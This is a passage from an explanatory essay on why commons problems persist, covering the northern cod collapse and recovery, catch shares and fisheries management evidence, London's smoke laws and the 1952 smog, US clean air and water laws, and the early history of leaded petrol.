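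The peak of 2.5 is uncertain because a stock model can easily count unreported catches as natural deaths. This one is designed to correct for incomplete reporting, but the department says it does not fully understand the large swings in natural mortality. The department has also favoured environmental explanations before. According to Hutchings and colleagues, its 1995 public report on Newfoundland fish gave about half of its overview to environmental causes and almost none to the evidence for overfishing. That year the department reprimanded one of its scientists for saying "It is simply overfishing" to a newspaper.

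Fishing killed more adult cod than natural causes did for most of the period from the 1950s to the 1980s, so fleets had already reduced the stock when the cold came. The cold doesn't excuse the quotas, because more fish would have been left when conditions worsened if the regulator had kept to its own target. Rose and colleagues themselves say that environmental causes give managers more responsibility.

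### The recovery

The spawning stock began to grow again around 2010, helped by very little fishing. Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates that it grew from 338 kt at the start of 2024 to 542 kt (range 423 to 696 kt) at the start of 2026. The 2026 estimate is still below the 600 kt that officials thought possible by 1994.

The department sorts stocks into three zones by comparing each one's spawning stock with the level that would support the largest sustainable catch. A stock below 40% of that level is in the critical zone, and one above 80% is in the healthy zone. The department gives northern cod a 70% probability of being in the healthy zone, for the first time since the moratorium.

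Much of the improvement in the rating comes from a change in the standard. The limit reference point, which marks the top of the critical zone, used to be much higher. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Stock Assessment of Northern Cod (NAFO Divs. 2J3KL) in 2016* (2016) put a spawning stock of 300 kt at only 34% of the limit. The 2026 assessment puts the 284 kt estimated for 2022 at 120% of it. These figures imply that the limit has fallen from roughly 880 kt to 240 kt, although the comparison is approximate because the two assessments used different models. Under the old limit, today's 542 kt would still be deep in the critical zone.

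The old limit came from the average stock of the 1980s. In 2023 the department's scientists began calculating it from the conditions cod face now, including scarcer food and higher natural mortality. In the example fishery, if the carrying capacity halves from 1,000 kt to 500, the stock that gives the largest sustainable catch also halves, from 500 kt to 250. A stock of 200 kt then goes from 40% of that level to 80%, or from the edge of the critical zone to the edge of the healthy one, even though it has not grown. The 2026 assessment acknowledges that repeated downward revisions of this kind have improved the stock's status by more than the change in biomass alone would justify.

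The conservation group Oceana Canada made the same complaint more forcefully in *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* (2026). It objected that the department considered this same amount of fish critically depleted only a few years ago, and that capelin are at about 20% of their level before the collapse. It also denied that cod had increased meaningfully. That is hard to reconcile with a 60% rise in two years, but the estimates are revised between assessments. In 2025 the department's lead scientist for the stock, Paul Regular, told Sustainable Fisheries UW that there were about 524 kt in January of that year, and the 2026 assessment puts the figure for the same date at 449 kt. Someone comparing only the headline number from each year's assessment would have seen almost no growth.

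Jake Rice, the department's former chief scientist, defended the new standard in the same interviews, saying the ocean had changed so much that the old rebuilding target was no longer attainable. This is a good reason to use current conditions when setting next year's quota. But a standard that falls along with the sea's capacity to support cod can't show how much has been lost since the 1960s.

The government reopened the commercial fishery in 2024 with a quota of 18,000 tonnes and raised it to 38,000 the next year. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) announced 59,000 tonnes for 2026. The government argues that this is a total harvest rate of only 12%, from what it calls the largest spawning stock of cod in the world. Coastal communities will benefit most, since 70% of the quota goes to the inshore fleet. The government left the capelin quota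 unchanged to leave food for the cod.

Oceans North (2026), another conservation group, had asked the government to hold total removals at the previous year's 42,867 tonnes. The department's projections put a number on the difference:

| Yearly removals (tonnes) | Chance that the spawning stock shrinks by 2029 | Chance that it is in the critical zone in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 1% |
| 42,867 | 36% | 3% |
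| 64,301 | 44% | 5% |
| 85,734 | 53% | 8% |

The new quota is closest to the row for 64,301 tonnes, because other catches are added to it. Nobody measures the recreational catch directly, and the government has just extended recreational fishing to seven days a week.

The projections also depend on a model whose evidence conflicts, as it did in 1986. Scientists tag some cod and ask fishermen to return the tags, and they expected more tags to come back as catches grew. The number has not risen, and the department is leaving tagging data since 2020 out of the model until it finds out why. But the margin for error is much wider this time. In the years before 1986, fleets took about a third of the harvestable cod each year, while officials believed they took about half that.

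## How some fisheries recovered

A quota on the total catch can protect a fish stock if the regulator sets it low enough and enforces it, but the boats still compete for the fish it allows. At its most profitable, the example fishery has 600 kt of fish in the sea and a yearly catch of 96 kt worth $96 million. A fleet in no hurry could land that catch for $32 million. But if the regulator's only control is to close the season once the fleet has landed 96 kt, each owner buys a bigger engine or a second boat to reach the fish before the others. Spending can rise until it equals the $96 million the catch is worth. The stock then survives, but the fishery makes no profit, and owners with boats to pay off press the regulator for a larger quota.

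### What a catch share changes

A catch share is a secure right to a fixed fraction of the total allowed catch. In the example, the holder of a 1% share may land 0.96 kt at any time in the season. Nobody else can take that fish, so the holder gains nothing by hurrying and earns more by fishing cheaply or landing when prices are high. At the lower cost, the share earns $640,000 a year. If shares can be traded, an owner with high costs can sell to one with lower costs, as the power stations did with their sulphur permits.

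The share also gives its holder a stake in future catches. If overfishing has cut the stock to 200 kt, boats only break even. Closing the fishery for five years would bring the stock back above 600 kt. Under open access, no owner gains by waiting, because newcomers would take the recovered fish. The holder of a 1% share gives up almost no profit during the closure and can expect $640,000 a year after it. The price of the share rises as soon as buyers expect the recovery, so even an owner about to retire has a reason to support the closure.

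Catch shares don't remove the temptation to cheat. A holder who secretly lands an extra tonne keeps all the money from it and bears only about 1% of the damage to the stock, so somebody still has to check the landings.

Quotas also leave most of the sea unpriced. A kilo of small cod uses up as much quota as a kilo of large cod that sells for more, so crews have a reason to throw the small fish back dead. Nets also bring up other species, known as bycatch, and trawls can damage the seabed, which has no quota. Regulators can extend the system to cover some of this. British Columbia counts the fish that die after crews discard them. *Effects of Management Tactics on Meeting Conservation Objectives* (Melnychuk, Banobi and Hilborn, 2013) estimates that protecting two scarce rockfish reduced the catch of most other bottom-living stocks there by nearly 20%.

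When a government first hands out shares, they usually go to boat owners, and crews often get nothing. An owner can then stop fishing and rent out the quota, but someone who rents it for one season has little stake in the next. Isaksen and Richter (2018), in *Tragedy, property rights, and the commons*, note that such "absentee landlords" may weaken the sense of stewardship that shares are supposed to create.

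### Whether catch shares prevent collapse

*Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) uses records of 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003, 121 of which had adopted tradable catch shares by 2003. It counts a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10% of its highest catch up to then. By 2003, about 27% of the world's fisheries had collapsed, and the rate under catch shares was about half the rate elsewhere.

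However, governments do not hand out catch shares at random. Many of the 121 fisheries were in Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia, which may have had healthier stocks or better regulators to begin with. Costello and colleagues tried to account for this in three ways. They left out ecosystems and kinds of fish with no experience of catch shares, they matched fisheries that had shares with similar ones that did not, and they compared each fishery with its own past. The results were similar each time. In the matched comparisons, each additional year of catch shares lowered the chance of collapse by about half a percentage point, roughly offsetting the yearly rise in fisheries without them. They calculated that if all fisheries had switched to catch shares in 1970, only 9% would have been in collapse in 2003, but this assumes that the 121 fisheries are representative of the other 11,000.

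A small catch is also an imperfect sign of a small stock, because a strict quota can keep catches low even when fish are plentiful. The Canadian government thinks northern cod is probably healthy again, but the fishery would still count as collapsed because its 2026 quota is less than a tenth of the 1968 catch. Costello and colleagues argue that overcounting collapses makes it harder for their test to show a benefit from catch shares.

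Isaksen and Richter raised a more serious objection, that the condition of a fishery may affect whether it gets catch shares. A crisis can create support for reform, but so can healthy profits, because there is more to share. They followed more than 7,000 combinations of species and national waters, about 4% of which had adopted catch shares or similar fishing rights.

One of their methods, difference-in-differences, compares how much two groups change over the same period. From 1975 to 2005, the share of fisheries in collapse rose from 7% to 21% among those that adopted fishing rights at some point, and from 10% to 31% among the rest. Collapses became more common in both groups, but the increase was 14 percentage points in the first and 21 in the second, which suggests that the rights prevented a rise of about 7 points. The full estimates, which account for national income, sea temperature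 and other influences, range from 7 to 9 points.

This method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the reform. Isaksen and Richter found that the groups were already diverging before it, although adjusting for other influences removed much of the gap. The benefit was small for the first decade, then reached 7 points after 15 years and 21 points after 26.

They therefore also used an instrumental variable, something that makes fishing rights more likely but should have no other effect on the fish. It was the number of tradable permit schemes for forests, water, pollution and similar resources in the five nearest countries. A neighbour's forestry permits may make a government more willing to try fishing quotas, but they are unlikely to affect its fish in any other way. In two of four versions of this test, fishing rights lowered a fishery's chance of being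 in collapse by 13 to 15 percentage points, and in the other two there was no clear effect. Fishing rights reduced new collapses in all four versions. This is reasonable evidence that fishing rights help, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

The effect was larger where rights were tradable, the law protected ownership very strongly, the country was open to trade, and the fish were valuable and fast-growing. Legal protection matters because a holder who expects to lose the share has little reason to leave fish for later, and governments can make such rights nearly worthless, as happened with the American sulphur permits. Warm seas have many fast-growing species, but countries in several warm regions have weaker legal protection. Isaksen and Richter conclude that many fisheries have either the right fish or the right institutions, but rarely both.

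### Limits and enforcement

Even so, they think the state of a stock depends above all on the size of the total quota. Melnychuk, Banobi and Hilborn compared bottom-living fish along the Pacific coast of North America. Nearly all stocks in British Columbia were under individual quotas, while most Alaskan boats still raced each other for fish. Yet Alaska had not overfished any of these stocks since foreign fleets left in the late 1970s. Along the whole coast, fishing pressure averaged 40% of its target, and individual quotas made little difference to the state of the stocks.

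This conflicts with Costello's result less than it appears to. Isaksen and Richter cite later work by Costello and Corbett Grainger, who found that tradable quotas helped overfished stocks but had no effect on healthy ones. Regulators on the Pacific coast surveyed their fish carefully and catches rarely exceeded the quotas, so catch shares had little overfishing to prevent.

*Fisheries management impacts on target species status* (Melnychuk, Peterson and colleagues, 2017) surveyed experts on 28 countries that together land more than 80% of the world's catch. Of 13 features of fisheries management, the three most closely associated with good results were extensive stock assessments, strong limits on fishing and thorough enforcement. Controls on who may fish ranked ninth. The same experts rated both the management and the state of the fish stocks, so someone who thought well of an agency may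 have scored both too generously.

A later study, *Identifying management actions that promote sustainable fisheries* (Melnychuk, Kurota and colleagues, 2021), avoids part of this problem by using the recorded histories of 288 fisheries. It found that rebuilding plans, which sharply cut fishing on a depleted stock, did the most to help overfished stocks recover. Other measures also helped, and their benefits added up.

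*Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (Hilborn et al., 2020) found that among stocks that scientists assess, which supply about half the world's reported catch, abundance was rising on average and had reached proposed targets. Regions with less developed management had three times the fishing pressure and half the abundance. *Recovery of assessed global fish stocks remains uncertain* (Britten, Duarte and Worm, 2021) replied that the average depends on how one combines very different stocks. For example, if one stock is at 170% of its target and another is at 30%, their simple average is exactly on target, even though the second stock is badly depleted.

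### Ostrom's answer to Hardin

Hardin thought a commons needed either private owners or government control. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom described communities that had managed pastures, forests, irrigation canals and fishing grounds themselves, some for centuries. She compared these with cases where shared management failed and identified eight design principles.

In the lasting cases, everyone knew who could use the resource and where its boundaries were. The rules suited local conditions, and most of the people who had to follow them could help change them. Users, or monitors who answered to them, watched the resource and the people using it. Penalties started small and grew with repeat offences. People could settle disputes quickly and cheaply, and the government let them make their own rules. If the resource was part of something larger, such as a river that fed many canals,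 small groups worked within larger ones.

The inshore fishery at Alanya, on Turkey's south coast, met several of these principles. In the early 1970s its roughly 100 fishers were fighting over the best spots, sometimes violently. The local cooperative spent about ten years developing a rotation. Each September the fishers drew lots for a list of named sites, spaced so that one net would not block another. Every boat moved one site east each day until January, then one site west each day, so everyone got a turn at the best sites as the fish migrated. Enforcement took almost no effort, because a fisher due at a good site would arrive early and object if someone else was there. Ostrom still judged the system fragile. It had no firm limit on the number of fishers and no cap on the catch.

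The fishery at Bodrum, on Turkey's Aegean coast, met almost none of the principles. Trawlers worked close to shore despite a rule against it, while small boats, charter boats and sport divers went after the same fish. A cooperative tried to mediate between them and failed.

Ostrom's cases were small, involving between 50 and 15,000 people, and each lay within a single country. Fishers at Alanya could see who was on their site, but fishers in small boats off Newfoundland could not monitor European trawlers far offshore. Local control is even harder when fish travel long distances. In Isaksen and Richter's data for 1975, highly migratory species made up 5% of the fisheries that adopted fishing rights at some point, compared with 27% of the rest.

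### The state of the world's stocks

The 2026 edition of FAO's *The State of World Fisheries and Aquaculture* classes 62.4% of assessed marine stocks as sustainably fished in 2023. Global Seafood Alliance's *Aquaculture now supplies most of the fish people eat* puts the 2021 figure at 64.5%. FAO recently changed its method and now counts 2,665 stocks instead of about 500. Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026) explains that most of the increase in the count comes from splitting stocks that FAO used to combine. For instance, FAO used to count European hake in the Mediterranean as one stock and now counts it as 12.

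The old method had put the 2021 figure at 62.3%, so changing the method moved the figure about as much as two years of fishing did. The 64.5% comes from a 2025 review in which FAO had already expanded its list to 2,570 stocks. FAO then added 95 more, and Wyke's *Five takeaways from the FAO's SOFIA Report 2026* attributes part of the latest fall to new stocks and updated methods. The percentages imply that about 1,660 stocks were sustainably fished in both years, while the number of overfished stocks rose from about 910 to 1,000. Much of the fall could therefore be due to which stocks FAO added.

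Larger stocks tend to be in better condition. Sustainably fished stocks supplied 72.6% of landings in 2023, which the Marine Stewardship Council, a body that certifies fisheries, called encouraging (MSC, 2026). However, Farming News' *FAO releases the most detailed global assessment of marine fish stocks* gives 77.2% for the previous review, so the share of landings from sustainably fished stocks fell by more than the share of stocks that are sustainably fished.

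The differences between regions are much larger than the change over time:

| Region | Stocks fished sustainably |
|---|---|
| Antarctic | 100% |
| Northeast Pacific | 89.3% |
| Southwest Pacific | 86.8% |
| Eastern Central Atlantic | 47.1% |
| Mediterranean and Black Sea | 45.7% |

The Antarctic figure covers only 15 stocks. The Mediterranean ranks last but is improving. The General Fisheries Commission for the Mediterranean reports that fishing pressure there halved between 2013 and 2023, while the biomass of assessed commercial species grew by 25%. India, Indonesia and China take 30% to 40% of the world's catch, but *More management measures lead to healthier fish populations* (2021) describes most of their catch as essentially unassessed.

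Manuel Barange, who directs FAO's fisheries division, told Mongabay that insufficient management is a bigger problem than illegal fishing. He said valuable fish such as tuna attract money for stock assessments, whereas managing a cheap fish like Senegalese sardinella would be "financially crippling". So once somebody can limit the catch, a high price can pay for protecting the fish instead of just attracting more boats.

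### The high seas and subsidies

No single government can limit the catch beyond 200 miles from shore, so countries have to agree on limits through regional organizations. Wyke reports that just over 91% of assessed tuna stocks are sustainably fished, even though tuna move between national waters and the high seas. For deep-sea stocks the figure is only 29%, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Historic FAO report offers clearest ever picture of global marine fish stocks*. Many deep-sea fish grow slowly, so even a little overfishing can deplete them. The High Seas Treaty, in force since January 2026, lets countries create protected areas on the high seas but leaves catch limits to the regional organizations.

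Many governments also pay people to fish more, for instance by subsidizing fuel or new boats. If a government paid half the running costs in the example fishery, the open-access stock would fall from 200 kt to 100 kt and the yearly catch from 64 kt to 36 kt. The subsidy would cost $36 million a year, as much as the catch is worth. In the survey of 28 countries, Melnychuk and colleagues found that subsidies of this kind were associated with worse management, and spending on research and enforcement with better management.

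In its 2026 report, the FAO calls on governments to end harmful subsidies, according to UN News' *Global fish production hits new high, but climate threats loom* (2026). The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies, which took effect in September 2025, bans subsidies for illegal fishing and for fishing on unregulated parts of the high seas. It also restricts subsidies for fishing overfished stocks. But when members adopted it in 2022, they left general subsidies for larger fleets to further negotiations.

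## Why London's smoke took a century to regulate

Anyone could see the smoke over Victorian London, unlike the state of the cod stock. Parliament passed the first smoke law for the capital in 1853. It did not pass a national law against smoke from household fires, one of the largest sources, until 1956.

### Laws that left out the fireplace

The police enforced the laws of 1853 and 1856, which applied to factories, public baths, steamboats on the Thames and other users of steam furnaces. The Public Health Act of 1875 dealt with smoke in other towns. In 1891 London's sanitary authorities took over enforcement from the police, but officials still brought few prosecutions. Farran explains in *The Great London Smog of 1952* that they had to prove the smoke was "black", which was hard, and that factory owners could blame the chimneys of nearby houses.

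In *Clearing the air*, Mosley identifies three flaws in these laws up to 1926. First, they required only the "best practicable means" of reducing smoke, which in practice meant equipment that an industrialist could install at a cost he thought reasonable, so the standard depended on the owner's costs and ignored the harm to neighbours. Second, fines were so low that it was cheaper to pay them than to stop the smoke, and they worked like one of Pigou's taxes set at a small fraction of the damage. Third, the laws exempted household fires and trades such as glass and ceramics that needed heat only intermittently.

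The harm from London's smoke was known long before the smoke was regulated, but reformers lacked trusted measurements. In 1880 the meteorologist Rollo Russell blamed smoke from more than a million household chimneys, combined with fog, for killing some 2,000 Londoners in about two weeks. By 1900 bronchitis was the most common cause of death in England, killing 50,000 to 70,000 people a year. Mosley (2009), in *'A Network of Trust'*, describes how scientists in different cities each used their own methods, so nobody could compare the results or say with confidence how much of the smoke came from homes. A committee began to standardize the instruments only in 1912.

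People in industrial towns also saw smoke as a sign of work and wages, and the chairman of Manchester's largest cotton company called it the "incense of industry". Most families loved their coal fires, so politicians saw few votes in restricting them.

By 1920 a government committee had identified household coal as a serious danger to health and the source of about half the country's smoke. It recommended smokeless heating in new public housing. The government rejected the recommendation as too expensive when the country urgently needed cheap homes, according to Davies's *Breathing Clean Air* (2025). The Act of 1926 let local authorities require smokeless heating in new buildings but excluded dwellings. Its supporters in the House of Lords argued that no cheap smokeless fuel was available.

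Even households that hated the smoke had little reason to stop burning coal. As late as 1946, an official report found that heating a room continuously with coal cost about half as much as with gas or electricity. A family that switched would have paid about twice as much and still breathed the smoke from every other chimney in the street. Most families also rented, and few landlords would pay for a new heating appliance when the tenants and their neighbours got the benefit.

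### December 1952

On 5 December 1952, cold, still air settled over London and trapped the smoke for five days. The Greater London Authority reports that smoke concentrations rose from 490 micrograms per cubic metre on 4 December to 4,460 on the 7th and 8th. The current legal limit for particles is 50, which a place may exceed on no more than 35 days a year.

During the smog, newspapers wrote about cancelled football matches, street crime and the death of prize cattle at an agricultural show. The human deaths showed up later, in the weekly registration figures. In inner London, 945 people died in the week ending 6 December, about the usual number for winter. The next week 2,484 died, and the week after that 1,523. Ten weeks after the smog, the General Register Office estimated that there had been about 4,000 extra deaths across Greater London.

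The official count stopped at 20 December, although deaths stayed high for months. Between 21 December and the end of February, 8,275 more Londoners died than in the same weeks of the previous winter. The government attributed this to influenza. The later estimate of 12,000 adds these deaths to the original 4,000, on the grounds that influenza could explain only a few of them. In one London medical practice, 6% of patients caught influenza that winter, and about 0.2% of the practice's influenza patients died over the years. Those rates imply about 1,000 influenza deaths in a population of 8.6 million, and other methods give up to 1,400. Subtracting the influenza deaths from the combined total leaves about 11,000.

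Even if all the influenza deaths the government estimated for the country had happened in London, about 2,600 of the later deaths would remain unexplained. The official figure was therefore almost certainly too low. But the air stayed unusually dirty through January, so some of the 11,000 probably died from ordinary winter smoke rather than the smoke of those five days.

### The government gives way

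After the smog, Harold Macmillan, the minister responsible, resisted an inquiry for nearly six months. Roy Parker, a professor of social policy, gave several reasons at a seminar transcribed in *The Big Smoke* (Berridge and Taylor, 2005). Macmillan was preoccupied with a promise to build 300,000 houses, and his ministry had only one civil servant working on air pollution. About 12 million household grates could not burn smokeless fuel, which was in short supply anyway. The Conservatives also feared that voters would punish them for interfering with coal fires. In a 1953 memorandum, Macmillan wrote that the government could not do very much, but "we can seem to be very busy".

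Parker thought Macmillan changed his mind in May 1953 because another smog might come the next winter, and because influential Conservative backbenchers wanted the country to depend less on coal, partly to weaken the miners' union. If Parker is right, the inquiry resulted partly from a political dispute unrelated to health.

The committee of inquiry, chaired by the industrialist Hugh Beaver, published its final report in November 1954. It estimated that air pollution did £250 million of damage a year, not counting illness and death, and that smoky fires wasted another £25–50 million of heat. It argued that there was little justification for making industry pay to reduce smoke if nobody dealt with household chimneys. The committee thought its proposals might cut smoke by as much as 80% within 10 to 15 years.

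Gerald Nabarro, a Conservative backbencher, then introduced his own bill, which was based on the report and which the National Smoke Abatement Society had helped to draft. He withdrew it when the government promised legislation. The government's bill, which became the Clean Air Act on 5 July 1956, was somewhat weaker. It gave factories up to seven years to comply and did nothing about sulphur dioxide.

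### What the Act changed

The Act banned dark smoke from chimneys throughout the country, with exceptions, and let local authorities declare smoke control areas, where chimneys could emit no smoke. Inspectors there no longer had to argue about how black the smoke was. Everyone in an area had to switch by the same date, so each family that gave up its coal fire also got cleaner air because its neighbours had switched.

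Grants covered 70% of the cost of converting a home, 40% from central government and 30% from the local authority. The Beaver Committee had estimated the cost at £10, roughly a week's pay for a manual worker, so a household would pay about £3. The maximum fine was also £10. Families who wanted to keep an open fire could burn coke or manufactured briquettes in it, and from 1964 the grants also covered gas and electric heaters.

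Progress was still slow, because the Act allowed local authorities to create these areas but didn't require them to. The government asked 325 authorities in the smokiest districts to draw up programmes, and by 1970 only 12 had completed them. Coke ran short as the gas industry stopped making gas from coal. Mining families resented losing the free or cheap coal they received as part of a miner's pay. Another smog killed about 700 people in London in December 1962. A second Act in 1968 required reluctant councils to submit plans, but Greater Manchester did not finish its programme until 1990.

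### The law or the gas fire

London's air may have begun to improve long before 1956. In 1905 the meteorologist Frederick Brodie reported that the number of foggy days had risen until about 1890 and then fallen, which he attributed to changes in coal smoke. Clay and Troesken (2010), in *Did Frederick Brodie Discover the World's First Environmental Kuznets Curve?*, checked his figures against independent sources and found them consistent. Brodie listed legal changes among several causes, so the Victorian laws may have achieved more than their critics thought.

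The best estimate of the law's effect after 1956 comes from Fukushima's *The UK Clean Air Act, black smoke, and infant mortality* (2021). She studied 58 English boroughs outside London as smoke control areas spread through them. Families burned much more coal in winter, so she compared the change in winter smoke with the change in summer smoke within each borough. Smoke control areas accounted for 18% of the total fall in smoke between 1957 and 1973.

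This figure probably understates the Act's effect. Smoke control areas covered only about 35% of the land in these boroughs by 1973. The method also can't detect the effect of the nationwide ban on dark smoke, which applied in every borough at once. The Act may have had a larger effect in London, where smoke control areas covered three quarters of the city by 1970.

*The long-term human capital and health impacts of a pollution reduction programme* (Fukushima, von Hinke and Sørensen, 2024) used readings from individual monitoring stations instead. After a smoke control area took effect, smoke inside it was about 18% below the average level beforehand. The match with the earlier 18% is a coincidence, because this figure measures the effect on a single neighbourhood, while the earlier one is a share of the fall across whole boroughs. Sulphur dioxide didn't change, because smokeless fuel contained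 about as much sulphur as ordinary coal.

Sulphur dioxide therefore gives a rough idea of how changes other than the smoke law affected the air. At a monitoring site in Westminster, it fell from over 300 micrograms per cubic metre in 1962 to 100 in 1982, while smoke fell by more than half. The Greater London Authority credits the closure or relocation of power stations and the use of cleaner fuels such as gas. These changes would have removed much of the smoke even without a smoke law, although the grants paid for some of the new gas heaters.

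Household coal use had already started to fall before North Sea gas began to arrive in 1967. It roughly halved between 1956 and 1970, from 37.5 to 19 million tonnes. If the country had waited for gas, more people would have died. Fukushima estimates that extending smoke control from none of a borough to all of it prevented 4 to 5 infant deaths per 1,000 births in winter. Fukushima and colleagues found that babies conceived after a smoke control area took effect weighed 70 to 80 grams more at birth and were about a centimetre taller as adults.

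### The Thames in 1858

Parliament dealt with London's sewage much faster. In June 1858, hot weather made the filth in the Thames smell so bad that members could hardly use the rooms overlooking the river. Benjamin Disraeli, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, introduced a bill on 15 July, and it became law on 2 August. It let the Metropolitan Board of Works borrow £3 million to build sewers, which Londoners would repay through a local tax. The engineer Joseph Bazalgette built a network that carried the sewage east of the city.

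Parliament took more than three years to pass a law after the 1952 smog, even though the smog seems to have affected its own members. Donald Acheson, who was a hospital doctor at the time and later became England's chief medical officer, recalled at the same seminar as Parker that the fog had been thickest in Westminster.

The sewage problem also had a simpler solution. One public body could build the sewers with borrowed money, and no family had to change how it lived. To clear the smoke, millions of households had to replace their fires, and there wasn't enough fuel for the new ones. Bazalgette's plans had also been ready for about two years while officials argued over the cost and where the sewers should empty. Cholera had killed roughly 25,000 Londoners in two epidemics in the decade before the Great Stink, so even this quick response came late. At first the sewers only moved the problem,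 because they discharged untreated sewage further downstream.

### American air and water

The United States passed much stronger air and water pollution laws in the early 1970s. Currie and Walker (2019), in *What Do Economists Have to Say about the Clean Air Act 50 Years after the Establishment of the Environmental Protection Agency?*, credit the Clean Air Act with much of the large improvement in American air. In a 1997 study, EPA estimated the Act's benefits from 1970 to 1990 at about $22 trillion and its costs at about $0.5 trillion. EPA had an interest in finding that its rules worked, but even if it overstated the benefits tenfold, they would still exceed the costs.

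The fear for jobs had some basis. Walker (2013), in *The Transitional Costs of Sectoral Reallocation*, followed workers in industries that came under new limits after 1990. On average they lost about 20% of one year's earnings, spread over several years, mostly because some lost their jobs and found worse-paid ones. The losses totaled about $5.4 billion, a small fraction of the estimated health benefits, but the people who breathed the cleaner air did not compensate the workers.

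The results for water are less favourable. *Consequences of the Clean Water Act and the Demand for Water Quality* (Keiser and Shapiro, 2019) analysed 50 million readings from 240,000 sites. The share of waters safe for fishing grew by 12 percentage points between 1972 and 2001. Federal grants for sewage treatment caused part of the improvement, and making one mile of river fishable for a year cost about $1.5 million. Homes near the cleaner rivers rose in value, but only by about a quarter of the grants' cost.

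Much of the difference comes from how the pollution reaches people. Everyone breathes outdoor air. If cleaner air lowers the yearly risk of death by 1 in 10,000 for 200 million people, it saves 20,000 lives a year, worth $120 billion at $6 million each. (In 2026 EPA stopped putting a money value on such benefits when it writes rules for fine particles and ozone.) Hardly anyone in the United States drinks river water that hasn't been through a treatment plant, so a cleaner river saves few lives. Most of its measured value comes from fishing, swimming and the view. If making a mile of river fishable brings 5,000 extra fishing trips a year, each trip has to be worth $300 to cover the cost.

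The Clean Water Act also has a gap similar to the one in the old smoke laws. It strictly regulates factories and sewage works but largely exempts the fertilizer and manure that wash off farmland. As a result, regulators have often had to pursue expensive pollution cuts at treatment plants when cuts on farms would have been cheaper.

Some of the shortfall may reflect unmeasured benefits. House prices don't capture the benefits to anglers who drive in from another county, any health benefits that buyers don't know about, or the value to people who are glad the river is clean but never visit it. Keiser and Shapiro found in a separate review, *US Water Pollution Regulation over the Past Half Century* (2019), that most recent studies put the benefits of cleaning up rivers and lakes below the costs, but they warned that the studies may leave out several important kinds of benefit.

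## Why leaded petrol lasted a century

Leaded petrol first went on sale in the United States in 1923, and Algeria used up the last known stock for cars in July 2021. The lead stopped knock, the premature ignition of fuel that reduces an engine's power. Physicians had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, but car exhaust exposed each person to only a little lead, and nobody could count the victims the way registrars counted the dead after London's smog.

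### Why the harm was hard to see

Lead left the exhaust pipe as fine dust. People breathed it in, and small children swallowed it with the dirt on their hands. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* lists effects including lower intelligence and shorter attention in children, and high blood pressure, heart disease and stroke in adults. All of these have other causes and may appear years after exposure, while the driver got a smoother engine straight away. As with London's coal fires, a family that paid extra for cleaner fuel would still have breathed everyone else's pollution.

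Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, write that an average loss of 5 IQ points roughly doubles the number of people with severe mental handicaps and halves the number who are exceptionally gifted. The share of people scoring below 70 rises from about 2.3% to 4.8%, and the share above 130 falls from about 2.3% to 1%. Among a million children, about 48,000 would score below 70 instead of 23,000, but no doctor could say which of them would have scored above 70 without lead.

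Researchers also had no unexposed children to study. In the late 1970s, 78% of American children aged one to five had at least 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. Needleman and Gee cite an analysis of seven groups of children in which an increase from below 1 to 10 micrograms was associated with a loss of about six IQ points, and an increase from 10 to 20 with a much smaller loss. A study comparing children at 10 with children at 20 would have missed the larger loss, because both groups had already suffered it.

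### The refinery deaths and the 1925 hearing

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that tetraethyl lead prevented engine knock, and that a penny's worth treated a gallon. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) reports that Midgley calculated the additive could earn 3 cents a gallon on a fifth of the petrol market, or about $36 million a year. When the US Public Health Service asked about the danger to the public, he replied that the company had considered it seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken".

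General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Corporation in 1924 to sell the lead additive under a name that left out the word "lead". That October, workers making it at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery began to hallucinate and turn violent. At least five died and 33 went to hospital. Kovarik counts at least 12 more deaths at plants run by DuPont and General Motors. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol.

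The Surgeon General held a hearing on leaded petrol in Washington on 20 May 1925. The dead workers had handled the concentrated additive, so the industry could argue that their deaths were poor evidence of the danger to the public. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, said that 27 months of public use should have revealed any poisonings. Few people knew that he was a paid consultant to Ethyl. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on lead, asked how anyone could control exposure across a whole country when lead still poisoned people in even the most strictly run factories.

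The health experts wanted the industry to prove the fuel safe before selling it. Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called it an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments.

Other ways of preventing knock already existed. Petrol containing 10% to 20% alcohol worked about as well as leaded petrol, and Midgley had driven to an engineers' meeting in 1921 on a 30% alcohol blend. A month before the hearing, he told chemists that tetraethyl lead was the only material available. The Surgeon General had planned to spend days on alternatives, but the hearing ended in under seven hours without examining them. Alcohol might still have cost more than lead. Midgley had estimated that making it from farm waste would cost $2 a gallon, although the Ford Motor Company reported figures of 10 to 20 cents.

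The Surgeon General then appointed a committee, which had seven months to report and based its findings on 252 drivers, garage hands and other workers. The committee saw "no good grounds" for a ban, though it warned that wider use and longer exposure might cause chronic disease. It asked the government to keep investigating, but the government did not fund the research.

### Forty years of industry research

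Needleman and Gee report that Ethyl and General Motors conducted and paid for all studies of the additive over the next 40 years. The leading researcher, Robert Kehoe, was both a professor at the University of Cincinnati and Ethyl's medical director. He compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same plant and found lead in both groups. He concluded that lead was naturally present in the body and couldn't be very harmful at such levels.

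Critics objected that the whole plant was contaminated. Kehoe then tested farmers in a remote village outside Mexico City and found lead in them, their food and their utensils. The findings showed that lead was widespread, but he mistook them for evidence that it was natural and safe. Doctors used his thresholds for poisoning, 80 micrograms for adults and 60 for children, for decades.

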